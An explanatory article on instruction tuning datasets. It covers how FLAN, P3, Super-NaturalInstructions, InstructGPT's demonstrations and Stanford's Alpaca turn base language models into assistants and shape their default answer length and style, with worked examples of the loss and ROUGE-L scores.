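# Instruction tuning datasets: how Alpaca and other collections of examples shape a language model's default behaviour

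## Base models and training on instruction–response pairs

An instruction tuning dataset is a collection of requests paired with the responses a developer wants a language model to give. Developers use these datasets to turn a *base model*, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. Given a stretch of text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It learns to do this from a very large body of mostly web text, in a stage called pretraining. *Instruction tuning*, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes afterwards and is far shorter.

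Some instruction tuning datasets consist of old language-processing exercises with one-word answers, and others come from logs of real chats. Stanford's Alpaca has 52,000 examples that another model wrote, while LIMA has 1,000 curated ones. Models trained on these datasets differ in the length, layout and warmth of their answers, and in what they decline to do. Many of these differences come from the training responses.

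### What a base model does with a question

GPT-3, the best-known base model of its time, learnt to predict the next word of internet text, as OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains. Nobody had trained it to carry out a user's task, so it could continue a request instead of answering it. In a sample that OpenAI published, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 wrote four similar requests, about the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, the tuned version, began to explain the moon landing.

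GPT-3 was continuing the text, not refusing. A line like that one often appears in a list of similar lines, such as a worksheet or a set of essay titles, so another such line is a likely continuation. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) also attributes this behaviour to lists of questions in the training text. Further questions are only one common outcome. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) also saw base models repeat the question, add background to it, or give a rambling answer.

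A base model's odd output can still contain the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009, much like scraps of text from a web page. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model built on the same base, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

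*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the probability a model gives to the matching response for an Alpaca instruction with the probability it gives to a response to a different instruction. The base model Llama-2-7B ranked the matching response higher 80.4% of the time, and the figure after instruction tuning was 77.4%. The base model therefore already connects requests with suitable responses, but both responses can be much less probable than another kind of continuation, such as a further item in a list.

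The same seems to hold for harder tasks. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested base models on multi-step tasks, using a simple system prompt and a lenient parser for their tool calls. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the base version of Gemma-4 31B solved over 85% of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the tuned version. One success in 128 is a generous standard, and the tuned models did better on a single attempt, but the base model could already solve most of these tasks without tuning.

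Recent base models tend to see more instruction-style text in training than GPT-3 did. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several of them 500 mathematics questions with no formatting. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question, while DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining text included questions joined to their answers. Other developers openly add such text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe including instruction data in the later part of base training. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), a share of about 1% is enough to reduce the amount of instruction tuning needed later. The simple contrast between base models that continue text and tuned models that answer questions therefore applies mostly to older base models, such as the first LLaMA models,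 which much of the early open work used.

### The template and the signal to stop

Each example pairs an instruction with the wanted response. Before training, a script uses a *chat template* to join the two into one sequence. The sequence contains a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and an *end-of-turn token*, in that order. A conversation with several turns repeats this pattern. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) put twelve datasets of very different origin into one such format.

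Ordinary words are unreliable markers because a user may well type "User:" in the middle of a question. Patel describes the usual remedy, which is to add tokens to the vocabulary that no typed text can produce. The markers' names hardly matter. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced the labels for user and assistant with A and B, their conclusions did not change.

The model predicts the end-of-turn token as it predicts any other token, and when it appears, the software that runs the model halts the output. Since every training response ends with this token, the model learns to give it a high probability wherever an answer like those in the training data would be complete. That point may come after one word or five paragraphs, depending on how long the training responses are. To show the change, Lambert suggests tuning a small OLMo 2 base model on No Robots, a dataset of human-written examples,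 and printing its output as training proceeds. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers, but a few hundred steps later it gives concise answers and stops.

### The loss

Training adjusts the model so as to reduce a number, the loss. For one formatted example the loss is

L = −Σ log p(t_j | t_1 ... t_{j−1}), summed over response tokens only.

Here t_j is the token at position j in the whole sequence. The bar means "given", so p(t_j | t_1 ... t_{j−1}) is the probability that the model assigns to t_j given all the tokens before it. The logarithm is natural, and Σ sums over every position j in the response, including the end-of-turn token. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign keeps L at zero or above. L would be zero only if the model gave every response token a probability of 1.

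The instruction appears to the right of the bar but adds no terms to the loss, a convention researchers call *loss masking*. The model receives the instruction as input but is not trained to write one. Lambert notes that the loss is otherwise the same as in pretraining. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats masking as one choice among many and proposes separate weights for prompt and response tokens. Conventional masking sets these weights to 0 and 1, respectively.

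The formula has no term for whether a response is true, kind or useful; the only target is the text in the dataset. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of token, so an opening "Certainly!" counts in the same way as the date or name the user wanted.

### A toy example

In this invented example, a base model receives the question "Is a whale a fish?" and has only three possible continuations, each treated as a single token to keep the arithmetic simple. The model gives another question a probability of 0.6, a short answer 0.3 and a long answer 0.1.

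The model computes these probabilities from a score for each continuation. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the training response is the short answer, the loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.20. One step of gradient descent on the scores, with a step size of 1, raises the score of the short answer by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. It lowers each of the other scores by its own probability, 0.6 for the extra question and 0.1 for the long answer. Multiplying each old probability by *e* to the power of its score change gives 0.3 × e^0.7 ≈ 0.604, 0.6 × e^−0.6 ≈ 0.329 and 0.1 × e^−0.1 ≈ 0.090. Dividing these by their total of about 1.024 gives the second row of the table.

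| Training | Another question | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| One step on the short answer | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Three steps on the short answer | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| One step on the long answer | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Three steps on the long answer | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

Training on either dataset soon makes the extra question unlikely, and the choice of dataset determines which kind of answer replaces it. With one of them, the long answer is by far the most likely after three steps, even though it began as the least likely of the three.

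In the toy model, each score is a separate number that belongs to one question. A real model computes the scores for every question with the same parameters, so an update that makes the assistant marker lead into a short answer about whales also changes what follows the marker after a question about tax law. Across thousands of examples, the parts of the updates specific to whales or tax change the parameters in different directions. But all the examples begin answering at the marker, keep to a certain length and stop, so the parts of the updates that teach this habit add up. The model then applies the habit to new questions, using content it mostly had already.

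### Style, default behaviour and knowledge

Here are four invented responses to the same question. A base model might carry on with a quiz:

> Is a dolphin a fish? Is a seahorse a fish? Answers on page 12.

After training on academic task data, a model tends to give a bare label:

> no

A dataset of brief answers leads to a sentence:

> No, a whale is a mammal.

And a model that has learnt from chats with an assistant might produce this:

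> Good question! Whales look a lot like fish, but they are actually mammals.
>
> They breathe air through lungs, give birth to live young and feed them on milk. Fish take in oxygen through gills, and most of them lay eggs.
>
> Would you like to know how whales came to live in the sea?

The last three agree on the fact but differ in *response style*, which is the length, structure, tone and wording of an answer, as distinct from whether its content is right. *Default behaviour* is a wider term for what a model does when the prompt does not say how to answer. It covers the model's usual style, the stance it takes on disputed matters and its readiness to refuse. Defaults do not limit ability, so the chatty model can usually answer in one word if asked.

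Ettinger and colleagues found an extreme case of a model's output style hiding its knowledge. When they included special chat tokens in the later part of base training, the model began to produce those tokens in its own output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. With the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The score fell mainly because the scoring program could no longer pick out the answers, so the zero is weak evidence of the model's arithmetic ability. They left the special tokens for the instruction tuning stage.

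To separate style from knowledge, Lin and colleagues had a tuned model write answers and checked how highly the base model ranked each token it chose. Across 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens on which the two models differed most were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here", and the differences were largest at the start of an answer. They took this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim from the LIMA paper that tuning mainly teaches a model which format to use.

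The evidence is good but narrower than the percentages suggest. At every position, the base model was given the tuned model's earlier words, so the test shows how it continues an answer already under way, not that it would have begun one. A small share of tokens can also carry much of the meaning. For example, an early "cannot" turns help into a refusal. Lambert rejects the hypothesis as a general account because heavier post-training, especially reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, has raised reasoning scores as well as changed the style of answers. The idea that the data draw out and shape what is already present better fits the results of a brief round of instruction tuning. OpenAI made a similar point about InstructGPT, whose entire tuning process used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, leaving little room to teach new abilities.

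Most developers follow instruction tuning with *preference optimisation*, in which people or a model compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. Instruction tuning teaches the model the answering format that this stage needs, and the comparisons then adjust tone, warmth and other qualities that are hard to capture in a single correct response.

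Researchers often compare two models by *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a human or model judge prefers one model's answer to the other's. A win rate of 50% means the two are level. Hewitt and colleagues used a language model as the judge and found that the base Llama-2-7B won only 2.4% of the time against its instruction-tuned counterpart. Yet the two had been almost equally good at telling a response that matched the prompt from one that didn't. A win rate reflects both style and content, so a low one can come from either.

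## FLAN and other collections built from academic tasks

By 2021, language-processing researchers had built hundreds of datasets for training and testing programs on narrow tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Every record already had a correct answer, so someone only had to write the instruction to turn it into an instruction tuning example. These examples, called *academic task data*, made up most of the public instruction tuning data before 2023.

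Two large collections appeared in the autumn of 2021. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google rewrote 62 public datasets as instructions and used them to train a model called FLAN (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021). A month later, Sanh, Webson and colleagues introduced the Public Pool of Prompts (P3) and T0, a model trained on part of it (*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, 2021). Thirty-six contributors wrote P3's 2,073 prompts, which cover 177 datasets.

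### One record, from dataset to target

The CommitmentBank, one of the datasets in FLAN, tests *natural language inference*, which means deciding whether a claim follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. In one record, a speaker talks about watching television on an exercise bike and adds, "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The claim is "she really enjoys it", and the label is contradiction.

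Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset. A template is a short instruction with gaps for the record's fields. The one for this example contains the passage, a question about whether the claim follows from it, and the permitted answers under the word OPTIONS: "Yes", "No", and "It's impossible to say". The target, the text the model learns to produce, is "No".

P3 has a separate template for the target. One of its inference prompts reads "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and its target template converts the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction into yes, maybe and no. With the exercise bike record, this would give a new question and the same one-word answer, followed by an end marker. Extra templates vary the instruction but not the response.

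Some targets are longer. Both groups included prompts that reverse a task, such as by asking for a film review to match a given sentiment or a document to match a given summary. Of FLAN's 62 datasets, 23 involve translation, summarisation or putting structured data into sentences. Most of the others call for a label, a choice from a list or a short phrase. Both groups cut off every target at 256 tokens, so neither model could learn to write a long essay.

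### FLAN's tests on unseen tasks

Wei and colleagues tested whether a model trained on many tasks could do a new one *zero-shot*, meaning from an instruction with no worked examples in the prompt. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. To test inference, they left every inference dataset out of training, along with the paraphrase datasets, which they considered too similar. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, so FLAN is a family of models. All of them started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters.

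FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both were tested zero-shot and FLAN used the template that had done best on a small development set. On ten datasets, zero-shot FLAN also beat GPT-3 when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Those scores are now of historical interest, but comparing FLAN with its own base model still helps explain what instruction tuning does.

| Held-out dataset | Base model, no examples | Base model, 5 or 10 examples | FLAN, no examples |
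|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews (% correct) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge (% exact match) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| French to English translation (BLEU, a word-overlap score) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| ANLI R1, difficult inference (% correct) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

On the first three datasets, a few examples in the prompt helped the base model about as much as instruction tuning did. LaMDA-PT could already answer the trivia questions and translate French, and tuning made it do so without examples. On ANLI, where guessing would score 33.3%, examples did not help but tuning added eight points, so tuning can do more than convey the format.

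Wei and colleagues tested the base model, LaMDA-PT, with prompts written for GPT-3, which present a task as text to continue, because it would have scored even lower with FLAN's own instructions. Asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, LaMDA-PT wrote "The dog runs after the cat". Tuning often helped little when the task was itself a continuation, such as finishing an incomplete sentence. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tasks that tested commonsense reasoning or coreference (identifying which person or thing a word refers to).

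In further experiments, removing the instructions from the training data, leaving only inputs and outputs, lowered the average score on four held-out task clusters from 55.2 to 37.3. Putting the dataset's name before each input instead gave a score of about 47. Adding more kinds of task improved results on unseen tasks, while adding more templates per dataset made almost no difference. Instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, possibly because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

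### T0, Super-NaturalInstructions and Flan 2022

T0 had only 11 billion parameters, yet it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Sanh and colleagues found that varied wording helped more than it had in the FLAN experiments. With more prompts per dataset, T0's typical score rose and depended less on the wording of test questions. They also trained a variant, T0++, on a wider mixture that included most of the datasets they had held out for testing.

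*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the range of tasks much further. Its 88 contributors supplied 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, with about five million examples. Each task has a full definition, averaging 57 words, instead of a one-line template, and includes sample right and wrong answers with an explanation of each. Where possible, contributors reused the instructions given to the human workers who made the original dataset, and the outputs were still those of the underlying tasks.

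Google then combined the original FLAN data, P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions with some reasoning, dialogue and programming data to make the Flan 2022 Collection, which has 1,836 tasks. Later work often calls it FLAN V2. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe it in *The Flan Collection*. To compare it fairly with the other collections, they trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on each and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 50.3% when trained on Flan 2022, 46.1% on an extended P3, 41.4% on the original FLAN and 35.6% on Super-NaturalInstructions.

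The last figure shows that training on many tasks doesn't guarantee a good result. Longpre and colleagues attribute Flan 2022's lead to the balance between sources and the mix of prompt formats, as well as the number of tasks. When they removed the turned-around tasks, the MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. They also found that models much smaller than FLAN's kept improving on unseen tasks as the number of training tasks grew, so the harm that Wei and colleagues saw below 8 billion parameters does not always occur.

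### Why the default became a label or a phrase

Academic datasets have short answers because a program can grade them. It can check "No" against "No", but a correct explanation can be worded in countless ways. Dataset builders therefore preferred tasks with one fixed answer, and instruction tuning then used those answers as model responses. A model trained on a million examples, most of them brief, learns to give a short answer and stop by default.

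When a question had a fixed set of answers, Sanh and colleagues computed the probability T0 gave each one and took the most probable as its choice, without having T0 write anything. A model could do well on such a test regardless of what it would have written on its own, so these tests gave researchers little reason to notice how models wrote.

Benchmark scores therefore can't show how long these models' answers ran when nobody specified a format. The evidence for a short default comes from the training data and a few published samples. Wei and colleagues got a story about a carrot from FLAN by imposing a minimum length of 150, generating sixteen versions and keeping the most probable one. The minimum suggests that FLAN tended to stop early, although they don't show what it wrote without one. In another sample, they asked FLAN to answer a question in Danish, and it translated the question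 instead. Most instructions that name a language in FLAN's data are for translation tasks, so the model may have learnt to treat any such instruction as a request to translate.

An experiment with Flan 2022 gives firmer evidence that the form of the responses matters. The collection includes *chain-of-thought* examples, in which the target works through a problem before giving the answer. Longpre and colleagues trained one model with these examples and another without them, then tested both on hard reasoning tasks with prompts that called for step-by-step work. The first model scored 33.9% and the second 18.2%. Training on bare answers had left the second model poor at working through problems step by step, even when prompted to do so.

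### The comparison with InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used requests from real users to test models trained on academic tasks. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's 1.2 million examples and, separately, on a million examples from the T0++ mixture. To make the test fair to the academic data, they saved versions of each model during training and kept the version of each that scored highest on their *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers human raters will prefer.

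InstructGPT started from the same GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations (example answers to a wide range of requests), and Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of them. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained the reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to raise InstructGPT's score on it. Their baseline, here called the demonstration model, was tuned only on the demonstrations.

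The test prompts came from OpenAI customers, who had typed them into a web page for trying out the company's models. None of these customers had supplied training prompts. Contractors rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7. Plain GPT-3 scored lowest, and the FLAN and T0 models scored about the same as GPT-3 with carefully chosen examples in its prompt. The demonstration model scored higher than all of these, and InstructGPT scored highest.

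| Training added to GPT-3 175B | Win rate against the demonstration model | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN data | 29.8% (±2) | 78% (±4) |
| T0++ data | 26.8% (±2) | 79% (±4) |
| Demonstrations and preference training (InstructGPT) | 73.4% (±2) | – |

Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 models as slightly worse than the demonstration model. That understates the gap, since a win rate below 30% is far below an even 50%. About 13,000 human-written examples produced a better assistant for these users than roughly a million academic ones.

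### Were the tasks wrong, or too alike?

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the result. Public datasets favour tasks that a program can score easily, and these were a small part of what customers wanted. Their inputs also lack variety, especially among the kinds that real users would type. To support the first reason, the researchers had contractors sort customers' prompts by use.

| Use | Share of prompts |
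|---|---|
| Generation (stories, adverts, emails and so on) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarisation | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Classification and both kinds of question answering make up about 18% of prompts, while generation and brainstorming make up about 57%. The mismatch is slightly smaller than these figures imply, because academic collections also include translation, which OpenAI counted as rewriting, and summarisation. But generation, brainstorming and chat, which together make up about 65% of prompts, have few close equivalents in FLAN or T0.

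The mismatch in tasks may not have caused the low ratings. If it did, the FLAN and T0 models should have come close to InstructGPT on classification and fallen well behind it on stories and adverts. The published comparison gives only overall rates, which aren't enough to test this.

The claim about variety has better support, although it is indirect. The FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more data of the same kind was no longer helping with customers' prompts. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, adding new kinds of task had helped, but adding new templates had not. Longpre and colleagues also found that scores on unseen tasks kept rising as they added tasks. Both sets of experiments used academic tests, however, so they show that variety helps a model with new academic tasks, but not that a wider academic collection would satisfy someone who wants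 an email written.

Both reasons concern the requests, but the responses also differed. Tasks that are easy to score usually have short, fixed answers, so selecting for easy scoring also selects for short responses. If the FLAN model answered a request for career advice in three words, it might have had too little practice with advice, or it might have learnt to give short answers. To separate these causes, researchers would need to keep the training questions the same and rewrite the answers.

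InstructGPT's win rates of 78% and 79% are especially poor evidence about style, because preference training had tuned it towards the judgement of the same pool of contractors that did the rating. The demonstration model is a closer comparison because, like FLAN, it had only supervised training, but its data differed from FLAN's in several ways at once. Its responses were written by people for the purpose, its requests were more like those in the test, and the contractors who wrote the demonstrations came from the same pool as the raters.

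The human demonstrations were also short, so they don't differ from academic answers simply by being long. The median was 18 tokens for prompts that contractors had invented and 39 for prompts from customers, which is a sentence or two. Under the contractors' rating instructions, a helpful answer is not "overly long or rambling", so the raters probably weren't just rewarding length, though a sentence or two is still much more useful than a label to someone who has asked for advice.

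### The reverse result, and the case for combining

Wang and colleagues trained Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-parameter model, on Super-NaturalInstructions and compared it with the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT on 119 unseen academic tasks in English. Tk-Instruct scored 9.9 points higher on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order.

ROUGE-L favours academic style. Suppose the reference answer is "no" and a model writes "No, a whale is a mammal." One of the model's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, and the whole reference appears, so recall is 1. The usual ROUGE-L score combines the two as 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1), or about 0.29, while a bare "no" would score 1. Some of Tk-Instruct's lead could therefore come from brevity, though it's unclear from the overall scores how much.

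OpenAI's own tests have the same weakness. DROP and SQuAD 2.0, both reading tests, measure word overlap with a brief target, so a fuller answer loses points even when it is correct. On DROP, whose questions often need some arithmetic, GPT-3 scored 27.5 zero-shot, the demonstration model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. On SQuAD 2.0, the scores were 64.3, 57.7 and 59.9. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax", meaning abilities that a model loses in becoming a better assistant, but the lower scores may partly reflect fuller answers.

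Each kind of training thus did best on tests that resembled its own data. Ouyang and colleagues still saw academic tasks as useful, because people do want models to classify text and answer questions about it. They write that the broadest instruction-following model "would combine both types of datasets".

Flan 2022 went some way towards this by adding dialogue and written-out reasoning. Longpre and colleagues also dispute the idea that academic data can't please users. They cite earlier Google work in which instruction tuning without human feedback improved people's ratings of open-ended answers as well as benchmark scores. They left human feedback out of the collection partly because so little was public. Other researchers were already trying a cheaper way to get open-ended examples. In Self-Instruct, from December 2022, a language model wrote them.

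## Alpaca and its 52,000 machine-written examples

A base model given a numbered list of tasks will usually add more tasks to it. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, used this tendency to produce instruction data with very little human work. They had GPT-3 make up tasks and answer them, then trained GPT-3 on the result. In March 2023 a group at Stanford University simplified the method, used a stronger model to write the examples, and trained a small assistant called Alpaca on them. The name also refers to the 52,000 examples themselves.

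### How Self-Instruct makes a dataset

Wang and colleagues, with their labmates, first wrote 175 *seed tasks*, each with an instruction and one worked example. The tasks include writing an email to turn down a job offer and listing exercises to do at home. A script and GPT-3 then repeat four steps.

1. The script picks eight instructions from the pool, six of them seeds and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier. It lists them as Tasks 1 to 8 and ends the prompt at "Task 9:", so GPT-3 carries on the list, as far as Task 15.
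2. GPT-3 reads 31 labelled examples and decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of answers.
3. GPT-3 writes an input if the instruction needs one, such as a paragraph to edit, and then the answer. For classification tasks it writes the answer first and then an input to match. In the usual order, most of its inputs suited the same answer. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
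4. The script deletes unusable and repeated material and adds the remaining instructions to the pool.

To find repetition, the script compares each new instruction with every instruction in the pool and keeps it only if the highest ROUGE-L score is below 0.7. This keeps the wording varied but does much less to vary the content. If the pool contains "Name three rivers in Africa" and GPT-3 generates "Name three countries in Africa", four of the five words match in order. Precision, recall and the score are all 0.8, so the script drops the new instruction even though it is a different question. "List five rivers found in Africa" shares only "rivers in Africa" with the instruction in the pool. Its precision is 3/6 and its recall 3/5, for a score of about 0.55, so the script keeps it even though it is nearly the same request.

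GPT-3 wrote 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples in this way, for about $600. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but only 58% had an acceptable answer, and 54% had no faults.

### What the data did for GPT-3

Training on these examples raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score on the 119 unseen tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions from 6.8 to 39.9. Text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

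Much of the gain may come from learning to stop. Wang and colleagues set no stopping point for the models in this test, and plain GPT-3 wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop. ROUGE-L penalises extra words, so this rambling would lower GPT-3's score even when its answer was right. T5-LM, an untuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 25.7, far above the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and a difference in ability is unlikely to explain that gap. The tuned model's score on these tasks also levelled off after only a few hundred instructions.

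A human test gives better evidence. Some of the researchers wrote 252 new instructions for things people might want from an assistant, such as emails, social media posts and code. Two of them graded the answers on a four-point scale without knowing which model had produced each one. GPT-3 trained on its own examples did much better than GPT-3 trained on similar amounts of T0 or Super-NaturalInstructions data. Its share of acceptable answers, counting those with minor flaws, came within 5 percentage points of text-davinci-001's.

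This comparison of datasets is fairer than OpenAI's because every version started from the same model, was trained on a similar number of examples and had no preference training. But like OpenAI's, it can't separate the effect of the requests from the effect of the answers.

The result also shows that training can help even when nearly half the examples are faulty. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples still had the right form or were partly correct. Beyond about 16,000 instructions, more data brought little improvement in the human test, but GPT-3 did 10% better when trained on a version in which text-davinci-003, then OpenAI's best general model, had rewritten all the answers.

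### Alpaca's changes to the method

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues set out to build an assistant on an academic budget, as they describe in *Alpaca*, their announcement of the model. They kept the 175 seeds and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write everything else. Alpaca's answers are therefore *imitation data*, meaning responses that another, usually stronger, model wrote. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-003 to follow instructions, using reinforcement learning on human feedback, so much of the human judgement behind Alpaca's answers came from OpenAI.

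The code repository that Stanford published lists several other changes, most of which made the process simpler or cheaper.

| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | GPT-3, a base model | text-davinci-003, a tuned model |
| Prompt | A list of eight instructions to continue | Written rules and three complete seed tasks |
| Most new tasks per request | 7 instructions | 16 instructions with inputs and answers |
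| Classification tasks | Separate procedure | Same procedure as the rest |
| Examples per instruction | About 1.6 on average | 1 |
| Total examples | 82,439 | 52,002 |
| Average answer | 18.9 words | 43.9 words |
| Cost of writing | About $600 | Under $500 |

GPT-3 needed a list to continue, but text-davinci-003 could also follow directions, so the Stanford group gave it written directions. They asked for varied verbs, a mix of questions and commands, tasks that a text-only model could complete, and answers under 100 words.

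In Stanford's generation script, each request contains these rules and three seed tasks. The model then writes further tasks, starting with the fourth, along with their inputs and answers. The script blocks the token that normally ends the output, so the model keeps adding tasks until it reaches the twentieth or runs out of space. The script then filters the results without checking whether the answers are right. It removes instructions that are very short, contain words such as "image" or "video", or score above 0.7 for similarity to an earlier instruction.

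### What a training example looks like

Each example has an instruction, an answer and, in about 40% of cases, an input such as an article to summarise. Before training, a script places these fields in a fixed template. The template below is filled in with a short example from *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), which took it from Alpaca or a corrected copy.

| Part of the template | Text |
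|---|---|
| Opening line | Below is an instruction that describes a task. |
| Request | Write a response that appropriately completes the request. |
| Under the heading "Instruction" | Name two deserts in the Sahara. |
| Under the heading "Response" | The two deserts [...] are the Great Western Erg and the Great Eastern Erg. |

If an example has an input, the template mentions it in the opening line and adds a heading for it. The template has no place for earlier messages, so every example is a single request and a single answer.

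Weber-Genzel and colleagues found two other examples that are less sound. In one, the task is to find the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The answer correctly gives the sum as 34 but divides it by five to get 6.4 instead of 6.8. In the other, the task is to sort ten fruits into three unnamed categories. The answer puts bananas, apples, pineapples, plums and cherries together as "Category 1", with no explanation.

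### The cost, and the share of training

The Stanford group used the examples to train LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Their first run took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors and cost less than $100 on most cloud providers. It went through the data three times in batches of 128, or about 1,200 model updates. The programmer Simon Willison noted when the dataset was released that the full file is 21.7 MB.

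The low price itself attracted attention. In *Alpaca a strong open source instruction following model*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant quoted the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought people had not realised "what a big deal" it was that Stanford had cheaply turned a base model into an assistant by using the output of a company's model.

The data were also tiny compared with LLaMA's pretraining. The average answer has 43.9 words, according to Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *CoachLM*, or about 65 tokens. This gives

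52,002 answers × 65 tokens ≈ 3.4 million tokens.

LLaMA 7B was pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 for every token in Alpaca's answers. Fine-tuning went through the data three times, and counting all three passes lowers the ratio to about 100,000 to one.

Like InstructGPT's tuning, Alpaca's is so small that it can teach the model little new knowledge. But all 52,002 examples train the same habit of giving a short answer and stopping, and the number of tokens doesn't reliably predict how strong that habit becomes.

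### The comparison with text-davinci-003

The five student authors tested Alpaca on the instructions that Wang and colleagues had written for their human test. They compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. Taori and colleagues were surprised that such a small model did so well.

The result is imprecise. The two figures add up to 179, fewer than the 252 instructions in the set, and Taori and colleagues don't report how many ties there were. If the 179 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so readers' true preference for Alpaca could be from about 43% to 58%. The Stanford Hashimoto Group's *Alpaca Model Card* adds that the group trained only one model of each size, so they didn't know how much the result would vary between training runs.

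Disagreement between raters can also make two models look closer than they are. Dubois and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Alpaca, found that two people judging the same pair of answers agreed only 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If one answer in each pair is truly better and every rater has the same chance of spotting it, 66% agreement means that a rater picks the better answer about 78% of the time. A model that was truly better on 60% of requests would then win only about 56% of comparisons.

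The choice of test may have helped Alpaca too. The same research team wrote both the test instructions and the seed tasks used to generate Alpaca's data. Few of the test instructions are close copies of the seed tasks, but the seed tasks overlap more with this test than with Super-NaturalInstructions (average ROUGE-L scores of 0.34 and 0.21).

Dubois and colleagues later built a broader test with 805 instructions from five sources. They trained LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of the Alpaca examples, and this model won 44% of comparisons with text-davinci-003. It was trained on less data than Alpaca, so this doesn't replicate the first experiment, but the original result doesn't rule out a similar win rate for Alpaca itself.

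The 90–89 result is evidence that a few readers liked the two models' answers about equally on single requests of this kind. The comparison did not cover longer conversations or include a separate check of facts. Taori and colleagues thought that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. Readers can like two models equally even when one is less accurate, especially if they would have to look up an answer to know it was wrong.

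### Brief answers by default

Three hours of training on the Alpaca data turned LLaMA 7B from a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Its answers are mostly well written but shorter than ChatGPT's at the time. Taori and colleagues attribute the shorter length to text-davinci-003, whose answers were also shorter than ChatGPT's.

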